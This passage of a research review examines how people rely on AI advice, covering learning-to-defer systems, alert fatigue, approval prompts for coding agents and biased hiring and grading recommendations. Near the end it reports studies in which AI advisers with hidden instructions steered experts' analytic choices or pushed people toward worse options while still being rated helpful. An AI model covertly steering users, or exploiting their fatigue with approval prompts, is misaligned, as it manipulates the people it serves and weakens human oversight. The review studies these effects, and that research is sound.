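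The 1,565 participants estimated the number of dots in 16 images, each containing roughly 900 to 3,100 dots. For each image, they guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up. In most of the images the dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were much too low. Some participants saw an explanation of the algorithm's method, some learned the correct number after each round, some received both, and some received neither.

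The explanation made participants follow the algorithm less, but it didn't improve their accuracy and may have reduced it. They could tell that the estimate was too low but didn't know how much to add. Learning the correct numbers also reduced reliance, though by less, and improved accuracy. Participants who received both the explanation and the correct numbers were about as accurate as those who received neither.

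So people did move away from poor advice when they had a reason to, but disregarding it was not always wise. Among participants who had neither kind of help, the algorithm's biased estimate was still better than their own guesses in 14 of the 16 rounds, whereas among those who learned the correct numbers, their own guesses were better in 14 of the 16. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), compares algorithmic advice to goods whose quality buyers can't verify even after using them, which is a fair comparison for the participants who never learned the right answers.

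Even the improvement with feedback may not reflect learning about the algorithm. Someone who has just seen that an image contained 2,000 dots can use that number as a starting point for the next image and ignore the advice. Biermann and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation. It would also explain why the benefit of feedback didn't take time to build up.

For 302 of the 1,565 participants, who received both the explanation and the correct numbers, the images alternated between dots concentrated in the middle and dots spread evenly, for which the algorithm was accurate. Their final guesses were closer to the algorithm's estimates for the even images, which suggests that they had learned when to trust it. But accurate estimates are close to the truth, so participants who guessed well without the algorithm would also have ended up closer to its estimates for those images.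 The experiment is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't establish that people can limit their reliance on a model to the cases where it works.

### Early errors

People's first few cases with a model may influence them more than later ones. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies by Nourani and colleagues (2020) and Chacon and colleagues (2022) in which early mistakes led people to rely too little on an algorithm afterwards. Early correct advice can also lead people to rely on a model too much. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an experiment in which people checked whether cooks were following kitchen policies. Those who saw a correct AI suggestion first showed more automation bias than those who saw a wrong one first.

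If a model is right 80% of the time, one user in five will see it make an error on their first case. Two colleagues with the same model could therefore form different habits by chance. With enough experience their habits should converge, provided both keep finding out whether the model was right. In the Kovach experiment, where participants never found this out, they moved slightly less towards the advice just after the AI had contradicted a confident first estimate, but this difference almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Disagreeing with the AI seems to affect reliance much less than seeing it proved wrong.

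### Outcomes that nobody sees

Laboratory participants can learn the right answer after every round because the researcher knows it, but an employer who rejects an applicant never finds out how that applicant would have done. Research described in a press release from idw, a German science news service, found that decision-makers trusted a machine more after they followed a recommendation and it proved correct. When they decided not to act, they sometimes never learned whether the machine had been right, so their trust stayed the same. People who often override a machine by not acting may therefore never discover that they should have followed its advice.

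Suppose a model recommends 100 applicants, of whom 80 would do well. A recruiter who distrusts the model hires only 50 of them. If the recruiter's choices are no better than chance, 40 of the 50 new employees do well. The recruiter sees a success rate of 80% and may take it as proof of good judgement, because the recruiter can't see that 40 of the 50 rejected applicants would also have done well.

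The missing outcomes also hide some of the model's errors. A recruiter who follows advice to hire someone unsuitable will eventually see the mistake, but nobody notices when a recruiter follows advice to reject someone suitable. Experience can therefore teach people that a model is too optimistic, but rarely that it is too pessimistic. If the model is too pessimistic about one group, a recruiter who follows it will see nothing wrong. The recruiter could find out only by hiring some of the people the model advises against, and most of those hires would fail if the model is any good.

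Bail judges cannot see what detained defendants would have done if released. Similarly, a doctor performing a colonoscopy learns of an overlooked adenoma only if a later examination or a cancer reveals it. A doctor whose detection rate dropped from 28% to 22% would find no adenomas in about three-quarters of patients both before and after the drop, and could not notice the change from any single patient.

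Some outcomes appear too late to show which decision caused them. Parakh and Feigh studied this in a naval strategy game in which players divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to attack, and another how many to send to defend. The final score appeared at the end of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes. The timing of the defence mattered most. Sending defenders late and gradually worked best, but the defensive adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and together.

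After a bad result, players often delayed their attack instead, even when they kept the same defence, so they had noticed a problem but changed the wrong thing. The analysis covers only 26 players with six games each, and every player received delayed feedback, so it can't show that they would have done better with immediate results. The same difficulty arises outside games. A manager who learns after a year that a new employee is struggling may blame the model's recommendation, the interview or the training, and each explanation suggests a different change in how far to rely on the model.

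### How the three views fare

This evidence supports only a narrower version of the view that people learn the machine's bias. The best evidence that the bias outlasts the AI is still the errors that Vicente and Matute's participants repeated after it was withdrawn. The Polish study supports a different claim, because detection fell but nobody has shown that the doctors had begun to overlook the same growths as the AI, as they would if they had inherited its bias. People's own first answers were also no more accurate after 160 rounds with a fairly accurate AI, so exposure doesn't always change judgement.

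Missing outcomes support the view that bias comes from selective use more than they support the other views. When outcomes are missing, a recruiter or judge could override a model for the same kinds of people for years without discovering a mistake, even if they didn't want to favour anyone. But this view doesn't predict any particular trend in reliance, so it is hard to test against evidence on trends. Tentative evidence suggests that Virginia judges used their scores less over time, for instance, but any decline could reflect changing priorities, disappointment with a weak score or loss of interest.

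The view that people correct the machine and learn from it depends heavily on their getting feedback. Biermann and colleagues found that people gave better answers when they learned the truth after every round, but hardly any of the professional settings in this field offer that. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better while the AI was on but kept no clear benefit once it was off, which fits the result from Colorado. Where outcomes arrive late, or are known only for the people who were accepted, there is little reason to expect a second year of experience to correct mistakes that remain after the first.

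## Whether people stay attentive when the machine asks them to decide

Most people in the studies so far received advice on every case, or on cases picked at random. But many systems contact a person only at particular moments. An alert warns of a possible problem, such as a hospital patient developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A deferral passes a case to a person because the model's confidence is low, as when software removes obviously abusive posts and leaves doubtful ones to human moderators. An approval prompt asks for permission before an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps) runs a command or changes a file.

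These requests save people time, but they help only if people still think about each case they are asked to decide. The requests can also affect how well they think about it.

### When a model should hand over a case

Researchers call the standard theory of deferral "learning to defer". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a model that either answers or passes the case on. The training data include both the right answers and a person's answers, so the model can learn where each of them tends to go wrong. It should keep a case when:

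model's expected error < person's expected error + cost of asking

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 800 clear and 200 difficult. The model gets 2% of the clear scans and 15% of the difficult ones wrong. A doctor gets 8% of the difficult ones wrong, and the hospital counts every 100 requests to the doctor as equivalent to three errors. The doctor's total for difficult scans is therefore 8% + 3% = 11%, which is less than the model's 15%, so the model should hand them over. It should keep the clear scans, because even a doctor who made no errors would total 3%, more than the model's 2%. The system then makes 16 errors on the clear scans and 16 on the difficult ones, compared with 46 in all if the model handled every scan.

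If the doctor's error rate on difficult scans rises to 20% after a year, the model should keep these scans, since 20 + 3 is more than 15. But its rule still uses an error rate of 8%, so it continues to hand them over. The system then makes 16 + 40 = 56 errors, ten more than the model would make alone. The hospital will notice only if someone checks the doctor's answers.

Mozannar and Sontag's method could make this worse. It trains the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can become better at cases the person handles badly at the expense of those the person handles well. If the person then gets worse at the cases they used to handle well, the model may do poorly on them too.

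### Keeping track of a changing expert

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, propose a rule for handing cases to a person that adjusts as the person's accuracy changes. Their system uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. For each new case, the network receives the case and whether the person was right on the last handed-over case with a known answer, so it can hand over fewer cases when the person starts making mistakes. The researchers compared it with an ordinary deferral model that ignores time.

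| Task | Source of the change in accuracy | Expert's answers | Gain over the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos, three annotators | Real annotation sessions | Simulated | 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points of accuracy |
| Everyday photos, same annotators | Real annotation sessions | Real, replayed in order | 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points (the last could be chance) |
| Chest X-rays | Study of tired trainee radiologists, with the changes enlarged | Simulated | Ranks a scan with a finding above one without it 84% of the time, up from 79% |
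| Hate speech | Invented curves | Simulated | 0.9 to 1.4 points of accuracy |

Only the test with replayed answers used real people's decisions, and it probably overstates how well the method works. Mou and colleagues trained the system on each annotator's pattern of accuracy, which they had worked out from the same 200 answers they later replayed. In the simulated version of the photo task, the system kept most of its gain even without feedback on the expert's answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing in advance how the person would change, which a hospital would not know.

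Large changes also seem to be uncommon, at least in a short and easy task. Of 2,571 people, 18 had their accuracy fall by more than 10 points during the session, and the researchers chose their three annotators from those 18. They enlarged the radiologists' changes because more realistic ones were too small to affect who should decide. All these changes happen within a session or a working week, so the paper offers little evidence about how months of machine requests affect people.

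A system that adjusts in this way can also stop handing cases to someone who is having a bad day and then fail to detect when they recover, because it no longer receives their answers. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, address this by having the system sometimes choose at random among its options, including the available experts. This keeps information coming in, but some of the random choices will be wrong, which would be hard to justify in a hospital.

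### A stream of difficult cases

A person who sees only the cases a model defers on sees an unusual selection. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a model that looks for animals in photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The model deferred on about 1% of the photos. It was right about 98% of the time on the photos it classified itself, but only 58% of the time on those it deferred on.

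Someone who saw only the handed-over photos might reasonably conclude that the model is hardly better than guessing, and then ignore it on cases where it is nearly always right. Nearly half of the handed-over photos contain an animal, compared with about three in ten of all the cameras' photos, so a reviewer used to the higher rate might also see too many animals on returning to ordinary photos. Both effects are plausible, but Bondi and colleagues did not test for them. If they occur, they could also affect the labels reviewers supply for training the next model.

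The selection also makes a person's accuracy hard to interpret. Volunteers who had labelled a broader mix of these photos were right about 96% of the time. The 198 online participants, who saw only handed-over photos, were right 58% of the time when they received no information from the model. Much of that gap must come from the difficulty of the photos, although the participants were also different people with less practice. If a reviewer's accuracy fell like this after a deferral system was introduced, a manager could easily conclude that the reviewer's skill had declined when the work had become harder.

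### What people infer from a deferral

Telling people that the model is unsure can also change their answers. Bondi and colleagues showed each participant 80 photos that the model had handed over, along with the model's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both, or neither. Accuracy rose from 58.4% with no message to 61.9% when participants were told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photo, but they did not measure how long people looked. Adding the model's prediction made people less accurate. On photos that the model had got wrong, those who saw only its prediction were right 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

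Deferrals were less helpful in an experiment with 259 clinicians, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and a model gave a separate prediction for each condition. For half of the clinicians, the system hid the predictions most likely to mislead them and showed the message "the model defers to you".

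| On the conditions with mostly wrong predictions | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unnecessary treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden, with a deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the rise in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. Some may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Others may have focused on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. That could explain why the results differed from those of the Serengeti experiment, where each photo involved only one question. Clinicians also always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste may have contributed.

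Doctors are sometimes right to infer something about a patient from a deferral. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and the model correctly identifies 40 of them, correctly clears 30 of the other 50, and defers on the remaining 30. Only 10 of those 30 have pneumonia, so the deferral alone should lower a doctor's estimate from 50% to 33%. With other rates, it could raise the estimate. To interpret a deferral correctly, a doctor needs to know how often the model defers on patients with and without the condition, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study had no such figures.

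Experience with AI tools may help. Clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice missed treatments at a rate 13 percentage points higher with deferrals than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for those who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

### False alarms and the patients who lose by them

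Experience with false alarms can wrongly teach people to dismiss alerts. Suppose an alert detects 80% of sepsis cases and goes off for 10% of patients without sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom develop sepsis, it produces 16 true alarms and 98 false ones. A nurse who dismisses every alert will be right about 86% of them.

The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. It links frequent false alarms to staff ignoring alarms, and in some cases staff deliberately switched them off.

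People call this alert fatigue, but *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) points out that the concept is poorly defined. The paper separates two possible mechanisms. One is overload, in which people have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which they stop reacting to an alert they have seen many times. If overload is the cause, attention should recover on a quiet day, whereas desensitisation could persist even when there is little to do. Some dismissals may have neither cause. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

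If staff learn to dismiss alerts, some groups of patients will suffer more than others. Suppose the patients in the sepsis example are young, and that 100 of every 1,000 older patients develop sepsis. For the older patients, the same alert gives 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are true, compared with 14% for the younger patients. If staff learn to act on 80% of alerts about older patients and 40% of those about younger ones, they will respond to alerts for 64% of the older patients with sepsis but only 32% of the younger ones. The model detects 80% of sepsis cases in both groups, so the disparity arises because staff have learned to dismiss more of the alerts about younger patients.

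The same would happen to any group for whom the model gives more false alarms, for instance because it had little training data on them. If staff instead became less responsive to all alerts, false alarms about one group would also harm other groups. These disparities are plausible given the arithmetic, but they are not measured effects.

When a model tends to miss cases from a particular group, staff get no alert for those cases and may assume nothing is wrong, as Skitka's students did. People with good information of their own, like the child-protection staff in Allegheny County, may depend less on alerts.

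Hospitals often let staff mute an alert for a while, which can harm the patients the alert is meant to protect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a sepsis model in one regional health system. When the researchers simulated muting, the model's performance dropped, and it ranked a patient who would develop sepsis above one who wouldn't only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A likely reason is that patients who develop sepsis often set off false alarms early on, and muting these also hides later alerts that come when treatment is urgent. The researchers did not observe how staff behaved.

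### Approving what a coding agent does

Programmers who use AI agents may see dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved requests by default. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be higher. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, which suggests many people concentrate on riskier requests.

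Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Someone who read every prompt would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were harmful, so this figure doesn't show that users are careless. To measure attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

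This result is the clearest sign that attention falls as prompts accumulate, because the right answer was known. Fatigue seems to be only part of the problem, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so professionals might do better. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the figures to explain why an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most of the prompts.

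The best data on changes over months come from code review. When an agent proposes a change to a shared program, a human reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for corrections. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such proposals. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

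Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approvals of agent-written code better than justified trust does, because reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would also need fewer comments, and the code may have improved because companies updated their agents during the study. Two other findings suggest that better code isn't the full explanation. Approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, although the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects also fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. They may still not have been too lenient with the agents, which the researchers couldn't determine without a measure of code quality.

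Some users stop reviewing individual actions altogether. The Decoder, reporting on a study by Anthropic, says new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises steadily with experience. Growing trust is one explanation. Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never liked.

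Attention is also of limited use if the prompt doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports don't show how much automatic approval adds to the risk, because they leave out sessions that ended safely.

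Reducing the number of prompts also changes which ones people see. Claude Code returns to manual approval after Anthropic's automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users then get fewer requests, but these come from sessions where actions have repeatedly looked dangerous, much as deferrals come from the difficult cases. People might take these rarer requests more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Anthropic's experiment didn't test attention to rarer requests, because its participants were answering a steady stream of prompts.

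## Whether people notice biased advice and correct it

Anyone who read the dangerous command in Anthropic's test could see that it was wrong. A model's bias is harder to catch, because each recommendation can look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many cases. If the men and women in a pool of applicants are equally qualified, but a model recommends 50% of the men and 40% of the women, a recruiter who reviews 20 of each will typically see it recommend ten men and eight women. Chance often produces a gap that size. The recruiter would need to see about 200 of each, and keep count, before the gap began to stand out from chance.

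People may notice that advice is biased and still not correct it. A recruiter who knows that a model favours men may follow it anyway because it seems accurate or because overriding it takes effort. Failing to correct biased advice therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone missed the bias.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

European law relies on human oversight to prevent discrimination by AI. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight has that effect in an experiment with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024).

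First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. As job applicants, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to give back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

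Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to choose without AI, 474 to see a fair AI's grades and 477 to see a generic AI's grades. They told the generic group about the bias, warning them that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate and showing them on screen how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade.

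The professionals followed the two kinds of AI equally closely, which was not very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps better than the other's, they chose the better-graded applicant about 55% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and always following the AI would give 100%. A rate of 55% is what would result if people copied the AI in one pair out of ten and ignored it in the rest:

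0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%

Even this may overstate the AI's influence. Professionals without AI would also have picked some of the applicants it graded highly, because they valued the same qualities. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore accounted for the applicants' characteristics and found that the grades still mattered.

The Centre has summarised the result in two ways that seem to conflict but are compatible. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) describes overseers who "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both descriptions fit a weak influence that was the same for fair and unfair AI.

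Even a weak influence changed which applicants lost out. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. To see how this can happen, suppose people would choose the woman in 52% of mixed pairs, but in one pair out of ten they copy an AI that always prefers the man. They will then choose the woman in 0.9 × 52% = 47% of pairs. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the existing bias by nationality.

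The professionals had a financial reason not to correct the generic AI, since most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than they did from their own choices. The generic models were also more accurate (about 92% against 85%), although the researchers didn't test them on separate data. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

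The experiment also tested whether people use a model selectively. The professionals had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices equally with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The preferences did persist despite the advice, but having an AI did not let people act on them any more than they did without one.

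### Recommendations that favour one race

People followed biased recommendations much more closely in an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The 528 online participants spent up to four minutes on each set of five CVs and chose three candidates to interview. Each set included two qualified White men, two similarly qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one clearly unqualified candidate. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

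Participants first chose without AI. They then completed three more rounds, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the rate at which real language models preferred White candidates, or reversed it. For severe bias, the AI recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated share of rounds in which participants chose more White candidates than others.

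| How often the AI favoured White candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral (one candidate from each group) | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| About 25% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always | 90% | 85% |
| Never | 9% | 14% |

People's choices differed detectably from the AI's only when the bias was severe, and even then they stayed close to the AI's. The 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of the chosen candidates were White, since the majority group could take only two of the three places. If White candidates take two places in 90% of rounds and one in the rest, each has a 95% chance of selection, and each of the others has a 55% chance. The selection ratio is then 0.58, compared with about 1 for choices made without AI for the same jobs.

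Participants had little chance to notice the bias. The researchers hid the purpose of the experiment, and each person saw only one set of recommendations at each level of severity. A participant who saw the AI recommend two White men for one job might have thought they were the best candidates. The four qualified candidates were also so similar that following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. The experiment therefore shows how easily a model can influence a choice between nearly equal candidates, but not whether people would follow a biased model in choosing a worse candidate.

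A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Among people who called the recommendations poor, the share choosing mostly White candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 points when the AI recommended only candidates from the other racial group. People who said the recommendations weren't important to them hardly changed their choices when severe bias matched stereotypes about race and status, but their choices changed by 49 points on average when it went against those stereotypes. These comparisons are exploratory. In the same analysis, hiring experience and attitudes to race didn't help to explain how people chose.

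Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, here between race and social status. Companies use similar tests in bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could increase the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by 13%. None of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant, although the overall pattern was. The figure also combines rounds with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist biased advice.

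The analysis excludes 345 of the original 2,300 rounds because participants chose the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations. Leaving out the most careless choices may have made participants look more attentive than they were.

Why these participants followed the AI so much more closely than the European professionals did is unclear. One likely reason is that the European applicants differed in up to six visible ways, which gave the professionals grounds to choose for themselves. The professionals' experience and the bonus for choosing well may also have mattered. The warning about discrimination probably didn't make much difference, because it should have made professionals follow the generic AI less than the fair one.

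### Harsh and lenient marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied whether people correct errors that they could find within a single case. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student's exercise with five answers, labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. In the other, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark.

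When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if they believed the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if they believed it came from an AI. Adjusting for differences between the teachers increases the effect of the AI label from 0.20 to 0.30 points, which is 22% of the 1.39-point gap.

After a lenient proposal, the average gap was 1.93 points with a colleague's name and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI label could have reduced the gap by as much as 0.6 points or increased it by as much as 0.4, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks remains possible. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed the harsh and lenient versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them, so teachers do seem to treat an AI's harsh errors differently from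 its lenient ones.

The proposed mark made more difference than the label giving its supposed source. The proposed marks were wrong by three points. Even with the correct answers indicated, about half of that error remained on average when the mark was too harsh, and more than 60% when it was too lenient. People probably anchored on the proposal, whoever had supposedly made it.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI because strictness made it look competent. In their statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for most of the label's effect. But teachers gave these ratings after marking the work. Even in the harsh version, they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, so it is hard to see why they would defer to the AI for its competence.

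The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The researchers didn't detect it in older teachers or those less confident with technology, but the differences between these groups are uncertain. There is no sign that confidence with technology helped teachers catch the AI's mistakes.

### Who bears the uncorrected errors

The teachers lost nothing by leaving a mark too low, but a low mark would hurt a real student. Suppose a grading model marks one group of students three points too low and everyone else correctly. If teachers reviewed its marks as they did in this experiment, that group would still end up about 1.6 points behind. Goulas and colleagues warn that when schools persistently undervalue some students, society may invest too little in those students' skills.

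The teachers in this experiment did not compare groups of students. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), a trial registration, describes plans to test whether a student's name affects the mark for identical work, and whether AI support changes this. If teachers corrected wrongly low marks less often for some names, their review could widen a gap the model had created.

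Job applicants rarely know why an employer passed them over, whereas students can at least see a harsh mark and question it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, applicants earned a wage of about €4.30 only if a professional hired them, and they had no say in that decision. The professionals were best placed to correct the disparity, but most could have earned more by following the AI that favoured men, which gave them a reason to leave it alone.

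The model also strongly affects which group loses out. Without AI, Wilson's participants chose White and other candidates about equally often, but with it their choices shifted strongly towards whichever group it favoured. An employer could therefore change which applicants lose out by switching to another supplier's model, even if its recruiters' own prejudices stayed the same.

### Judgement calls with no right answer

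Much expert work involves choosing between two defensible options, so a reviewer would find no error in either choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that people who hand work to an AI agent still make these choices themselves. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests this assumption with 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data.

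The participants used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and advise it whether to extend or end an advisory programme for farmers. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions they had to make:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare the farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or their changes over time
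- whether to cover all the cooperative's members or only the farms in the programme
- whether to count each farm equally or give more weight to larger producers

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation, but participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

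Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. Because that option was picked by coin flip, they would have chosen it about half the time without the agent's influence. The agent therefore determined their choice in about 72% of cases and made no difference in the rest (0.72 × 100% + 0.28 × 50% = 86%). The same calculation gave 10% for the European professionals.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much less clear. Its lean raised the chance that participants would recommend the option it favoured by 17 percentage points, but this effect, which the researchers had preregistered for testing, was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They also found no significant evidence that the agent led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. With only 50 participants, the study could have missed moderate effects.

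The agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the analysis. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, the cooperative's board wanted the programme to raise productivity by about 3–4%. A choice such as how to measure productivity could move the estimate across this threshold and so change the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time.

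KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is less reassuring, but it is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one on the analytical decisions.

The agent probably improved the work in other ways. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. A manager reviewing the AI-assisted analyses would therefore find little to object to, even though the agent had settled many of the choices behind them.

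Expertise seems to help people find flaws more than it helps them resist biased advice. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals using an agent for a data-science assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they completed less. Such checking can find an invalid solution, but both options in the farming study were valid. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in that study, though a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

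In a single analysis, following the agent on a close call may be sensible, since it saves time and either option would do. The problem grows when many analysts use the same agent. Suppose five teams study the same question and must choose between two methods. If each team is equally likely to choose either method without an agent, the chance that all five choose the same one is about 6%. If they all use an agent that favours the same method and follow it 86% of the time, the chance rises to 47%. Readers could mistake this agreement for five independent judgements.

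### What people report about the agent's influence

Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants about their decisions after the task. Most accurately remembered their choices, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

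Turner takes this as a sign that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence. Glickman and Sharot's participants also misjudged how much different algorithms had influenced them. But the 15% figure measures what people disclosed, which may differ from what they knew. Someone asked to justify a method will usually explain why it is good and leave out who suggested it. The ownership ratings are better evidence that people underestimated the agent's influence, although they concern the final recommendation, on which the agent's direct effect was uncertain.

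People can also find an adviser helpful when it steers them toward a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional problems. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Some participants may have sensed a problem, but most gave no sign of it.

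### Giving up "I don't know"

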